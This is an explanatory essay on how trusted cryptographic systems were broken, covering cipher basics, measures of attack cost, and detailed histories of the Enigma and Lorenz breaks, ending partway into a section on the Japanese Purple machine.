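# Security systems that were trusted and later broken

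## What does it mean to say that a security system is broken?

Cryptography is the design of methods that protect information from an adversary by keeping a message secret, showing who sent it, or revealing that someone has altered it. Cryptanalysis is the work of defeating these methods. Governments, armies and companies have many times deployed systems they believed nobody could defeat, and later learned they were wrong. Examples include the cipher machines of the Second World War and the encryption in mobile phones, DVDs, car keys, wireless networks and web browsers. This history is now also useful in artificial intelligence, because developers rely on safeguards that no capable adversary has tested.

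Cryptographers use the word "broken" loosely. They may apply it to a system when the attack would take longer than the sun will last, or when a student can run the attack on a laptop. Telling these cases apart requires a few technical terms and some simple arithmetic.

### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a procedure that turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. A key is the secret value that controls this conversion. In the Caesar cipher, the key is a number, and the sender moves every letter that many places along the alphabet. With key 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. Only 25 shifts change the message, so an eavesdropper can try them all. Trying every possible key until one works is called brute force.

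A large number of keys does not make a cipher secure. Suppose the sender replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet. There are about 4 × 10^26 such alphabets, far too many to try by hand, but the cipher is easy to solve. As a study guide from Rutgers University explains, a fixed substitution relabels the letters without changing how often each occurs, so the most common symbol in a long English ciphertext probably stands for E. The attacker can work from these frequencies without searching the keys. The German Enigma machine had about 10^23 keys, and codebreakers also defeated it without trying them all.

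Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces this rule to an 1883 article on military cryptography. The reason for the rule is that users can replace a stolen key in minutes, whereas a method built into thousands of machines stays compromised once an enemy has captured or dismantled one of them.

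### Stream ciphers, block ciphers and shift registers

Computers encrypt a message's bits, usually by combining them with key bits using exclusive-or (XOR). XOR gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, so applying the same key bits twice restores the original. If the message is 0110 and the key bits are 1011, the ciphertext is 1101, and combining 1101 with 1011 gives back 0110.

A stream cipher uses a short key to generate a keystream, a long sequence of random-looking bits, and XORs it with the message. It is modeled on the one-time pad, whose key is truly random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. Under those conditions, the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message's content, however much computing power the eavesdropper has. A stream cipher gives up that guarantee because a short key is more convenient.

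Many cheap stream ciphers build their keystream from shift registers. A shift register is a row of stored bits that moves one place per step and computes each new bit from some of the old ones. For example, a four-bit register might start with 1000. At each step, the rightmost bit leaves as output, the others move right, and the XOR of what were the last two bits fills the gap on the left. The output is 000100110101111, and then it repeats. This looks patternless, and the circuit costs almost nothing to build, but any four consecutive output bits are the register's contents read from right to left, and anyone who knows them can compute every bit that follows. Designers therefore combine several registers, or step them irregularly, to try to hide the contents.

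A block cipher instead encrypts a fixed number of bits at once, and each key selects a different one-to-one table from plaintext blocks to ciphertext blocks. With two-bit blocks, one key might send 00 to 10, 01 to 11, 10 to 01 and 11 to 00. Real blocks have 64 or 128 bits, so nobody could write the table down, and the cipher computes each entry by repeating a scrambling step, called a round, perhaps ten or sixteen times. The sender can also use a block cipher to produce a keystream by encrypting successive values of a counter. The counter starts from a nonce, a number meant to be used only once with a given key.

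### What the attacker has to work with

Sometimes an eavesdropper has only ciphertext, but more often they also know or can guess some of the plaintext, because messages open with a standard header or a routine greeting. A known-plaintext attack uses this text, which wartime codebreakers called a crib. One known letter reveals the key of a Caesar cipher. XORing four known message bits with the matching ciphertext gives four bits of keystream, which reveal the whole state of the little register above.

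In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker gets the system to encrypt text the attacker has chosen. Anyone who can email an office that encrypts its stored mail can do this. The Rutgers guide treats resistance to this attack as the minimum for a modern cipher. A chosen-ciphertext attacker goes further, submitting ciphertexts for decryption and learning something from the result, even if it is only an error message. Block ciphers, for example, often need filler, called padding, at the end of a message. If a server's reaction reveals whether a decrypted message was correctly padded, the server is a padding oracle, and an attacker can use many such reactions to recover the message gradually.

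### Why a keystream must never repeat

Suppose a sender encrypts two messages, P1 and P2, with the same keystream K. The ciphertexts are P1 ⊕ K and P2 ⊕ K, where ⊕ is XOR. If an eavesdropper XORs the ciphertexts, the two copies of K cancel and leave P1 ⊕ P2, no matter how long the key is.

The same thing is easier to see with letters. We can number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and add the keystream to the message, starting again from A after Z.

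| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Keystream | X Q J Z M C |
| ATTACK, encrypted | X J C Z O M |
| DEFEND, encrypted | A U O D Z F |
| Second ciphertext minus first | 3, 11, 12, 4, 11, 19 |
| DEFEND minus ATTACK | 3, 11, 12, 4, 11, 19 |

An eavesdropper who sees only the two ciphertexts can compute the differences in the fourth row. If they guess that the first message is RETIRE and add the differences, the result is UPFMCX, so the guess is probably wrong. If they guess ATTACK, the result is DEFEND. Readable text in the second message is evidence that the guess at the first was correct, and each recovered fragment helps the eavesdropper guess the text around it. Nonces matter so much because a stream cipher produces the same keystream when both the key and the nonce are reused, which makes this attack possible.

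### Hash functions and the birthday estimate

If a sender picks nonces at random, we can estimate how soon one will repeat the same way we estimate how many people a room needs before two of them probably share a birthday.

Suppose we draw values at random from N equally likely possibilities. The second draw differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third differs from both earlier ones with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The probability of no repeat after k draws is the product of these terms, from 1 − 1/N to 1 − (k − 1)/N. For small x, 1 − x is approximately e^(−x), so the product is close to e^(−(1 + 2 + … + (k − 1))/N), which is about e^(−k²/2N). Setting this equal to one half gives k² = 2N ln 2, so k ≈ 1.18√N. For N = 365, k is about 22.5, which matches the birthday problem's answer of 23 people. A random 32-bit nonce has over four billion possible values, but a repeat becomes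 more likely than not after about 77,000 messages.

The estimate also sets a limit for hash functions. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short, fixed-length hash value that serves as its fingerprint. A toy version might number the letters from A = 1 and add them up, so CAT gives 3 + 1 + 20 = 24. ACT also gives 24. Two different inputs with the same hash value are called a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than hash values, but a good hash function makes them infeasible to find. With a 128-bit hash value, an attacker who hashes random files can expect a collision after about 2^64 of them, far fewer than the 2^128 possible values. A chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous than an arbitrary one because the attacker can freely choose the beginnings of both files, which could be two contracts with different terms.

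### Public keys, signatures and protocols

The ciphers so far use one key for both directions, so the two parties must share a secret before they can talk. Public-key encryption avoids this by having each user publish one key for encrypting and keep a related key secret for decrypting. RSA, the best-known scheme, can be shown with small numbers. If the recipient's public key is the pair 33 and 3, the sender encrypts the number 4 by computing 4³ = 64 and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The recipient's private exponent is 7, and dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves the remainder 4, the original number. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private exponent, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

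The same arithmetic makes a digital signature when it is run in the other direction. The owner of the private key computes 4⁷, whose remainder is 16, and anyone can check that 16³ leaves 4. In practice people sign the hash of a document, so a collision lets a signature on one document pass as a signature on another. A large quantum computer could quickly factor the numbers this arithmetic relies on, and a post-quantum scheme is a public-key scheme meant to resist attackers who have such a computer.

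A protocol is an agreed exchange of messages that uses these parts. When a driver unlocks a car, for example, the car might send a random number to the key fob, which encrypts it with a secret they share and sends it back. If the car repeats a number, a thief who recorded the earlier reply can replay it without knowing anything about the cipher. A protocol can also fail through a downgrade attack, in which the attacker makes two parties fall back to an older, weaker method that both still support.

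Other attacks exploit the program or chip that implements a design rather than the design itself. Suppose a device checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It responds slightly later when the first letter is correct. By timing the responses, an attacker can find the letters in turn in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts, whereas trying every possible password could take 26^8, or about 209 billion. Attacks that measure timing, power use or radio emissions are called side-channel attacks. Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that a single specification or programming error can make the most secure system completely insecure.

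### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure strength in bits. In its glossary entry for *security strength*, the American standards agency NIST defines a system as having S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. Each extra bit doubles the work. The figure is based on the best known attack, so it can be far below the length of the key, and a new attack can suddenly lower it.

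The table shows how long 2^S operations take at a billion a second, a plausible rate for one well-equipped machine, and at 10^21 a second, roughly the rate at which Bitcoin miners worldwide compute hashes, according to *Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash* (2026).

| Trials | At 10^9 a second | At 10^21 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 18 minutes | 1 billionth of a second |
| 2^56 | 2.3 years | 72 millionths of a second |
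| 2^80 | 38 million years | 20 minutes |
| 2^128 | 10^22 years | 11 billion years |

On average, a search finds the key halfway through, so the expected times are half of these. Mining chips compute only one hash function and can't be used to attack a cipher, but the second column shows how much hardware people will assemble when there is money in it. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient. There is some disagreement about whether 128 bits leaves enough safety margin. In 2007 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein predicted that his successors would consider 128-bit keys uncomfortably risky. Aumasson (2019) replies in *Too Much Crypto* that there is little meaningful difference in practical risk between 128 bits and 256.

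### Grades of break

In academic usage, a break is any attack that takes less work than brute force, as Schneier defines it in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*. If brute force takes 2^128 encryptions, an attack taking 2^110 qualifies, though nobody could run either. A published attack that takes less work than the designers claimed possible, but still too much to carry out, is a theoretical break. It is evidence that the cipher is weaker than its designers claimed, but it puts no messages at immediate risk. Some results are not even theoretical breaks of the full cipher. The attack by Nasr and Carlini in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts and reaches only seven of the ten rounds of AES, the standard modern block cipher.

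A practical break is an attack that someone has carried out on the real system or could afford to carry out. Aumasson calls a cipher "wounded" when an attack takes about 2^100 operations, because improvements might make the attack feasible, and "broken" when it takes about 2^80.

The exponent alone can mislead, though, because an attack also needs memory and data. Aumasson gives the example of MISTY1, a block cipher and international standard. One attack on it takes only 2^70 operations, but the attacker must first obtain the encryptions of all 2^64 possible blocks under the victim's key, about 150 billion gigabytes. The paper that announced the attack called it clearly impractical. Similarly, an attack that takes 2^100 steps and 2^99 units of storage is less practical than a 2^128 search split among 2^28 processors. The search would also finish in 2^100 steps, and that many processors are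 far easier to get than that much storage.

Real attackers may never use a known break. Criminals and spies take the easiest way in, so they may ignore a practical attack on a cipher if they can steal a password instead. Attackers may also use a break that the public doesn't know about, since anyone who can read an enemy's messages has every reason to keep quiet about it, as the Allies did with Enigma. The absence of a published attack is therefore weak evidence of security when few outsiders have examined the system. Nobody can prove mathematically that no shortcut exists for breaking the ciphers in everyday use, so confidence in them rests on other people having tried for years and failed.

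### Four dates

Four dates make it possible to compare cases. Deployment is when people began to rely on the system. The first published weakness is the earliest public demonstration that the system offers less security than its designers claimed, and it may be theoretical. The practical break is when a working attack appears. It usually follows a published weakness, though a system may have no known weakness before then. Retirement is when users stopped relying on the system, which may be years after a standards body told them to stop.

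According to the Rutgers guide, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American block cipher with a 56-bit key, was published in 1977, and a machine found a key by brute force 21 years later, in 1998. The warning users have is the time between the first published weakness and the practical break. They are then exposed for at least the time between the practical break and the system's retirement, and possibly longer, since an attacker may have secretly broken it earlier.

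## How was Enigma read while the German command trusted it?

Enigma was a portable cipher machine that a German firm sold to businesses in the 1920s. The German navy adopted it in 1926 and the army in 1928, and a stronger military version followed in 1930. Gaj and Orłowski's *Facts and myths of Enigma* puts the number of machines in use between 1935 and 1945 at more than 100,000. Polish mathematicians began reading the army's messages in December 1932, and the Allies went on reading Enigma traffic, with interruptions, until the war ended.

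### One key press

When an operator presses A, the right-hand rotor turns one place and current flows from the key to the plugboard, where ten cables swap ten pairs of letters. If a cable joins A and M, the current continues as M. It then crosses three rotors, wheels with 26 contacts on each face and scrambled wiring between the faces, so that each rotor exchanges the letter for another. The current then reaches the reflector, which joins its 26 contacts in 13 pairs and sends the current back through the rotors by a different path. If the current emerges at X, and X has no cable, lamp X lights and the operator writes down X.

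The right-hand rotor moves with every key press, the middle one usually once every 26 presses, and the left one rarely. The substitution therefore changes with each letter of the message, which makes simple frequency counts almost useless for breaking it.

At any one position, Enigma joined the letters in pairs. If A gave X, then X gave A, so the receiver could decrypt by setting up an identical machine and typing the ciphertext. The pairing also meant no letter could become itself. Historians usually attribute this to the reflector, but Thimbleby (2016), in *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses*, attributes it to the switches under the keys. Each letter's key and lamp shared one wire to the rotors, and pressing the key disconnected the lamp. A machine with 52 wires instead of 26 could have avoided both properties.

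### Why the number of settings misled

Every day the operators set up their machines from a printed list. For the army machine from December 1938, with the ten cables that became standard soon afterwards, the choices were these:

| Part of the daily setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Three rotors in order, from a set of five | 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 |
| Rotor positions | 26³ = 17,576 |
| Ten plugboard cables | 26! / (6! × 10! × 2^10) ≈ 1.5 × 10^14 |
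| All together | about 1.6 × 10^20 |

The number of plugboard settings is 26!/(6! × 10! × 2^10). There are 26! ways to order the alphabet, and the first twenty letters of each ordering can be paired off to give a setting. This counts each setting many times, so the total is divided by 6! because the order of the six unplugged letters makes no difference, by 10! because the order of the cables makes none, and by 2^10 because each cable works either way round. Trying 1.6 × 10^20 settings by brute force, at a billion a second, would take about 5,000 years. The figure of 10^23 for the whole machine also counts 676 settings of the rings that controlled when the rotors turned over.

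Enigma's key had about 67 bits, 47 of them from the plugboard. But the plugboard cables stayed in place all day and only relabeled letters on their way in and out of the rotors. If an attacker can find a feature of the traffic that the cables don't affect, there are only about a million rotor settings to test, and the attacker can work out the cables afterward. A password checker that stops at the first wrong letter has the same weakness, because an attacker can find the letters one at a time instead of searching every combination.

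### Rejewski's attack

If every message on a given day had started from the same rotor position, an eavesdropper could have counted letter frequencies among all the first letters, then all the second letters, and so on. To prevent this, each operator chose his own three letters, the message key, as the starting position for his message. To send the key to the receiver, he set the rotors to the day's common position, typed the three letters twice in case of radio errors, and sent the six resulting letters at the start of the message.

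Marian Rejewski, a young mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, saw that the repetition revealed information about the machine's substitutions at those six positions, which we can label A to F. The first and fourth letters of the header are the same letter enciphered under A and D. Suppose they are R and W. Then A turns the unknown letter into R, and D turns it into W. Since Enigma works both ways, A also turns R back into the unknown letter, so Rejewski could tell that applying A and then D takes R to W without knowing the letter itself. About 70 or 80 messages from one day were enough to fill in the whole tables for A followed by D, B followed by E, and C followed by F.

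An example with a six-letter alphabet shows why this gets around the plugboard. Suppose that A swaps a with b, c with d, and e with f, and that D swaps a with f, b with c, and d with e. Applying A and then D takes a to c, c to e, and e back to a, which is a cycle of length three. The other letters form a second cycle, from b to f to d and back to b. A plugboard cable that swaps a and b changes the cycles to b, c, e and a, f, d, but there are still two of length three. No arrangement of cables can change the lengths, because the cables only rename letters.

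With 26 letters, the cycles come in pairs of equal length, so each of the three tables has 101 possible patterns, which gives 1,030,301 combinations. Before December 1938 the machine had only three rotors, which allowed 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 rotor settings. Gaj and Orłowski explain that a day's pattern was therefore likely to fit one setting or only a few. The Poles built a device to work through all the settings and used the resulting catalog from 1936 to 1938. Once they had the rotor setting, they could find the cables fairly easily.

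None of this was possible without knowing the rotors' secret internal wiring, which Rejewski had worked out in 1932 by writing the six substitutions as equations. He separated A from D, and so on, by assuming that many lazy operators had chosen message keys such as AAA. The equations still had too many unknowns. The French then passed on documents from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher department and sold its papers. The documents included the daily settings for September and October 1932. From these, Rejewski knew how the plugboard had been cabled. He correctly guessed that the wires from the plugboard entered the rotors in alphabetical order, which let him solve the equations.

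Schmidt's documents helped the Poles break Enigma, but they were not enough on their own. French cryptologists saw the first of them in 1931 and declared Enigma unbreakable, and the British filed their copies and did nothing. Rejewski later showed that he could have broken Enigma with just one daily key, about a year of intercepts and much more computation. Nobody knows whether his original equations can be solved without any key.

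In September 1938 the Germans told operators to choose their own starting position for enciphering the message key, which made the catalog useless. The Poles responded within months with sets of perforated sheets and the *bomba*, a machine that linked six Enigmas and could find the rotor positions in two hours. In December two new rotors raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60, too many for the Poles to keep up with. In July 1939 the Poles gave everything they had to the French and British. In May 1940 the Germans stopped typing the message key twice, and the methods that depended on the repetition stopped working.

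### The bombe

By then Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, two mathematicians at the British codebreaking center at Bletchley Park, had designed the British bombe, a machine that used a crib, or a guessed piece of the original text, instead of the header. Military messages provided many cribs, including weather forecasts, addressees' full titles, reports that there was nothing to report, and messages that one network repeated to another in a different key.

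The codebreakers first had to decide where in the ciphertext a crib belonged. Suppose they expect the word WETTER, German for "weather":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crib | W | E | T | T | E | R |
| Ciphertext | E | T | W | K | M | B |

This placement is possible, but it would be impossible if the third ciphertext letter were T, because Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself. A random ciphertext letter matches the crib letter at the same position with probability 1/26, so a wrong placement of a 20-letter crib has no matches with probability (25/26)^20, or about 0.46. For a 50-letter crib, the probability is about 0.14. The codebreakers could therefore slide a long crib along the message and rule out most of the wrong placements by eye.

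The next step used loops of linked letters. Here position 1 links W to E, position 2 links E to T, and position 3 links T back to W. To test a rotor setting, a codebreaker guesses that the plugboard swaps W with A. Pressing W at position 1 then sends A into the rotors, and the setting determines what comes out, say G. Lamp E lit, so the plugboard must swap G with E. At position 2, G goes in and perhaps P comes out, so the plugboard must swap P with T. At position 3, P goes in, and A must come out because lamp W lit. If another letter comes out, the guess was wrong. If all 26 guesses about W fail, the rotor setting is wrong, however the plugboard is cabled.

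A wrong guess completes the loop by chance about once in 26 times, so a single loop leaves an average of one surviving guess at each wrong setting. Each extra loop divides the number of survivors by 26. With three loops, testing all 17,576 positions produces about 26 false alarms, and with four it produces about one. The bombe ran these tests electrically, on drums wired like Enigma's rotors.

Many cribs had too few loops. Welchman noticed that a cable works in both directions, so if the plugboard turns W into A, it must also turn A into W. His diagonal board wired this rule into the bombe, so any deduction about W also gave one about A, which could lead to a contradiction wherever A appeared in the crib, even outside a loop.

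A bombe took about 15 minutes to test one rotor order, so it could test all 60 in 15 hours. Britain eventually had about 210 bombes. The navy's Enigma was harder to break because its operators chose from eight rotors, which gave 336 orders. In February 1942 the U-boats added a fourth rotor. A three-rotor bombe would have needed six and a half hours per order to try all 26 positions of the fourth rotor, or about 91 days for all 336 orders. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that Bletchley Park could not read the U-boat cipher again until December and still had delays until late March 1943. American engineers tested the first of their own four-rotor bombes that May.

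### What the German inquiries found

From the first weeks of the war, the Germans had strong evidence that Enigma had been broken. After defeating Poland they found decrypts of their own messages, and captured Poles told them that the Polish bureau had broken the machine. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's once-secret history from the US National Security Agency, traces the German response. The prisoners could not explain the method because they did not know the mathematics. German cryptanalysts reviewed the machine and saw that enciphering the message key twice was a weakness, but they thought an attack would need a special machine or a very long job on punched-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed either. The Poles had in fact built the special machine. The Germans changed the header procedure in 1940 and went from six plugboard cables to ten. The extra cables multiplied the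 number of plugboard wirings by about 1,500 but would not have stopped a bombe.

In September 1941 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, raised the possibility that the code was compromised, because convoys kept avoiding his patrol lines. The naval staff replied that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question," according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. The staff still investigated but found no problem. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) covers the review. That same month the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission.

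In August 1943 German military intelligence passed on a report from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Allies were reading the orders to U-boats. The navy also noticed that Allied forces had appeared at all of its rendezvous over several days that month. The navy left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason. After the Allies sank a tanker and a submarine at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean in March 1944, it gave each U-boat its own Enigma settings.

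These explanations were plausible. Allied aircraft carried good radar, and direction-finding stations could locate a U-boat when it transmitted. A spy selling the daily settings would also have explained the leaks, and would have required new settings rather than 100,000 new machines. The navy admitted that the enemy had almost certainly read its cipher for a short time in 1943, but attributed this to captured or betrayed key material. Dönitz was still blaming radar at the Nuremberg trials.

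### What German cryptanalysts already knew

The American Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), which drew on interrogations of German specialists, found that they understood the machine well. They knew that the commercial Enigma, which had no plugboard, was solvable, and they had solved it themselves. Otto Buggisch, an army cryptanalyst, told interrogators from TICOM, the Allied committee that investigated German codebreaking, how the Germans had read the Enigma traffic of their ally Croatia. By 1943 the specialists also knew that a crib could in theory defeat the plugboard model. The faults Buggisch listed included the regular movement of the fast rotor, the rare movement of the others, the small set of rotors, and the fixed wiring of the reflector.

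In 1944 the German navy had a young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, study Enigma's security, and within months he had a method of solving it. The Army Security Agency says he needed a crib (a stretch of known or guessed plaintext) of 25 letters, while Meyer says 50. For the three-rotor machine, the method used 70,000 punched cards and about 220 hours of sorting, so ten sorting machines could test one crib in roughly a day. The navy gave him a medal and ordered rotor changes, but too late to matter. The army's and high command's cryptographers showed no sign of concern. A naval report that July accepted that an enemy could build a machine to solve Enigma, but said that testing this did not justify building one in Germany.

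So the Germans had found a practical break but treated it as theoretical. According to the Army Security Agency, their studies never used real intercepted traffic. Thimbleby mentions attempts to decrypt particular messages, but these lasted a few weeks at most. Nobody on the German side spent years trying to read a working network, as the British did, and that work taught the British how common cribs were.

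The Germans had also developed better parts for Enigma. One was a rotor with adjustable notches, which would have made the turnovers unpredictable. It was ready for production in February 1943, but the authorities delayed the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended. Another improvement was a reflector that operators could rewire. The air force introduced it in 1944, but the army said it was too much trouble. The US Army Security Agency thought that if all the German forces had used it, the Allies would have had too few solutions to supply cribs for the next ones.

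### Why the confidence lasted

One explanation is that large numbers misled the Germans, as the title of Ratcliff (2003), *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, suggests. Walther Fricke, a cryptanalyst at the high command, gave good evidence for this when he said his office had not thought the rewirable reflector important because "the plugboard was the real safeguard." But large numbers can't be the whole explanation, since the same experts knew about cribs. Their worst mistake was underestimating how much an enemy would spend. They pictured rooms of punched-card sorters, but the Allies built hundreds of bombes and employed thousands of people to use them.

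Ratcliff puts more weight on organization, and the details in Meyer support her. The army officer who held the captured Polish papers was on bad terms with his counterpart at the high command and never let him see them. The navy apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts. The high command didn't know about the agent's report from Washington, because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted the sharing of secrets. As a result, nobody could consider the Polish success, the report from Washington and Frowein's method together. OP-20-G's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume III* and the Army Security Agency's references to the navy's cipher security office also show that the office belonged to the navy's communications division, so the people investigating Enigma worked for the division that depended on it.

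Thimbleby's explanation is psychological. People who believe that a system works look for evidence that it does, and each complication they add makes it harder to question the basic design. This fits what the Germans did, since they kept adding rotors and cables but left the 26 wires unchanged. The claim is hard to test, though, and Thimbleby acknowledges the danger of hindsight. British codebreakers writing decades later also believed that Enigma needed its reciprocal wiring, so even people with no cipher to defend made the mistake.

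Allied secrecy also helped. Commanders could act on a decrypt only if a second source, such as a prisoner's statement or a direction-finding report, could explain the action, and the British often attributed the information to an imaginary agent. This kept proof from the Germans, but clues still reached them. The best explanation for why they made so little of those clues is that their agencies were divided and never seriously tried to break Enigma themselves.

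German confidence in Enigma varied. General Wolfgang Martini, the air force's chief signals officer, cut his estimate of its security from 100 to 80 percent after the Allied landings in North Africa, and he banned sending operational orders by radio. Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans were behaving as if they knew someone was reading their traffic. They forbade secret messages on Enigma in some services and split the traffic among many more keys. After the war the senior men told interrogators that the machine was unbreakable, but their wartime papers show more doubt.

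### Would good procedure have kept it safe?

Fricke believed that Enigma would have been secure if operators had obeyed the limits on message length. This view has some merit. Operators chose obvious message keys, and some did not move the rotors after inserting them, which revealed part of the day's setting. One Italian operator who had to send a dummy message pressed L over and over. Mavis Batey at Bletchley Park saw that the intercept contained no L, guessed why, and recovered the key. Discipline also made a measurable difference. In mid-November 1944 Bletchley Park was breaking 77 percent of air force traffic but only 18 percent of the army's, partly because the army was changing its call signs.

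The worst German mistake of the 1930s was instructing operators to type each message key twice. The catalog of cycle lengths exploited that repetition and would have worked even if every operator had chosen his key at random. The bombe didn't depend on operator errors either, because it needed only a crib, a few dozen letters of predictable text. An army that sends weather reports and addresses officers by their full titles will produce some every day. Stricter rules could have made cribs scarcer, and with enough luck the Allies might have run short, but the Army Security Agency reports that they regularly solved traffic that complied with the rules. Adding one rotor kept the Allies from reading U-boat messages for most of 1942, which no instruction to operators ever did.

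### The silence after the war

The British kept the secret for almost three decades, and Enigma machines remained in use around the world well after 1945. When a Polish book described the break in 1967, former German officers called it wishful thinking. Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's own codebreaking service, wrote in 1970 that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. He had talked to their specialists after the war and was sure they would have boasted about it. The British government confirmed the break in 1974.

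Cryptanalysts achieved a practical break of the plugboard Enigma two and a half years after it was deployed, but the first public account appeared 35 years after that. Someone searching the published record in 1960 would probably have found no successful attack on the military machine.

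## Did the other cipher machines of the Second World War do better?

Germany, Japan and the United States also relied on cipher machines that worked quite differently from Enigma. Enemy codebreakers read messages enciphered with the German Lorenz, the Japanese Purple and the American M-209, but nobody is known to have broken the American SIGABA during the war.

### Lorenz

From June 1941 the German high command used the Lorenz SZ40, which the British called Tunny, for radio messages to its army groups. The machine was attached to a teleprinter, whose code represents each character by five bits, and it encrypted the characters automatically as they went out.

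The Lorenz was a stream cipher that made its keystream with twelve wheels. Each wheel had between 23 and 61 cams around its rim, and the operator could set each cam to produce a 1 or a 0.

| Wheels | Number of cams | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Five "chi" wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | One place for every letter |
| Five "psi" wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All together or not at all |
| First motor wheel | 61 | One place for every letter |
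| Second motor wheel | 37 | One place when the first motor wheel gives a 1 |

The psi wheels moved when the second motor wheel gave a 1. At each step the chi wheels supplied five bits and the psi wheels five more, and the machine XORed the two groups to make a key character. If the chi wheels gave 10110 and the psi wheels 11100, the key character was 01010. XORing that with the letter M, 00111, gave 01101, which is P. Stanford University's *The Double Delta Attack* (2008) notes that someone who knew every cam setting would still face about 10^19 possible starting positions for each message.

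Operators were supposed to choose a new starting position for the wheels for every message. On 30 August 1941, one of them sent a message of about 4,000 letters from Vienna to Athens. According to Copeland's *Colossus*, radio noise garbled it and the receiving operator asked for it again. The sender put the wheels back to the same position and retyped the message, but he abbreviated words and changed the spacing. These changes gave the British new information, because identical text would have produced identical ciphertext.

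John Tiltman, a British army codebreaker, XORed the two ciphertexts to cancel the keystream. The 1945 *General Report on Tunny*, reproduced by Codes and Ciphers, explains that his colleagues had failed with earlier pairs because they couldn't tell which of two recovered fragments of text belonged to which ciphertext, and the wrong choice gave the wrong keystream. This time the two texts were nearly the same, so Tiltman could use the one that was ahead to predict the other. When the shorter message ended, he knew which text belonged to which ciphertext. After ten days he had 3,976 characters of keystream.

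Tiltman's *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution* recalls that the research section at Bletchley Park then studied the keystream for about four months without progress. William Tutte, a young chemist turned mathematician, had one clue. The twelve letters that announced each starting position seemed to allow 25 choices in most places but only 23 in the last. Tutte's lecture *FISH and I* describes how he wrote the first bit of every key character in rows of 575, or 23 × 25, so that a pattern with either period would line up vertically. He had little faith in the idea but "thought it best to seem busy."

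Few patterns lined up, but many repeated along a diagonal, which meant that the rows were one place too long. Rows of 574 worked better, and rows of 41, a factor of 574, worked better still, because Tutte had found the first chi wheel. When he removed its contribution, the remaining sequence nearly repeated every 43 places but sometimes paused, which revealed the first psi wheel. His colleagues analyzed the other four streams of bits, and early in 1942 they had the complete design of a machine that nobody in Britain had seen.

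Tutte thought the Germans would have got away with the repeated message if they had not also chosen cam patterns with too many long runs of the same symbol. They soon corrected the patterns, and his first method stopped working. They may have noticed the repeated message too, since Codes and Ciphers records that traffic almost stopped for a few days afterward. In October 1942 they replaced the twelve letters with a number that referred to a codebook. None of these changes affected how the psi wheels moved.

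### The test that Colossus ran

In November 1942 Tutte found a way to recover starting positions without relying on careless operators. It required the cam patterns, which the British could still get from occasional repeated settings. The method used differences, which are found by XORing each bit in a stream with the next one, so a 0 means that the two bits are the same. Whenever the psi wheels stood still, their differences were all 0.

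Tutte XORed the first two of the five streams and took the differences of the result. He calculated that the psi wheels would contribute 0 about 70 percent of the time, and German military text about 60 percent. At the correct starting position, the ciphertext matches the chi wheels when both contributions are 0 or both are 1, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. At a wrong starting position, about half the places match.

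The first two chi wheels have 41 × 31 = 1,271 joint positions. For a message of 10,000 letters, a wrong position gives about 5,000 matches and rarely as many as 5,200, while the right one gives about 5,400. The codebreakers could then set two more chi wheels in 598 trials and the last in 29. Codes and Ciphers' *Welcome to Anoraks Corner* puts the total at 1,898 trials, compared with 22 million for all five wheels at once. Codebreakers had also solved Enigma's key in parts.

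Testing the first pair of wheels still took nearly 13 million comparisons per message. The mathematician Max Newman proposed using electronic counters, but his first machine ran two paper tapes side by side, and they stretched and lost their alignment. Thomas Flowers, a telephone engineer, then built Colossus, which generated the chi patterns electronically with about 1,600 vacuum tubes. Codebreakers first used it on a message on 5 February 1944. At 5,000 characters a second, it could have tried all 1,271 positions on a 10,000-letter message in 42 minutes. Later models worked five times as fast, and ten were running when Germany surrendered.

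In December 1943 the Germans began widely using a device that let the message itself affect the keystream. This stopped the British from reading messages sent on the same setting, but Tutte's test still worked. To strengthen the machine, the designers had made the psi wheels pause, but Copeland argues that Tutte would have had no way in if those wheels had moved independently, or even regularly like the chi wheels.

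### Purple

In February 1939, Japan's foreign ministry introduced the machine Americans called Purple to encrypt its most secret diplomatic messages. It used stepping switches instead of rotors. These switches were telephone exchange parts that moved their contacts one position with each electrical pulse. Each switch had 25 positions, and each position scrambled the letters differently.

A plugboard divided the alphabet into a group of six letters and a group of twenty, and the machine enciphered each letter as one from the same group. The six went through one switch, which moved at every letter and so repeated after 25 letters. The twenty went through three switches in turn, which had 25³ = 15,625 combined positions.

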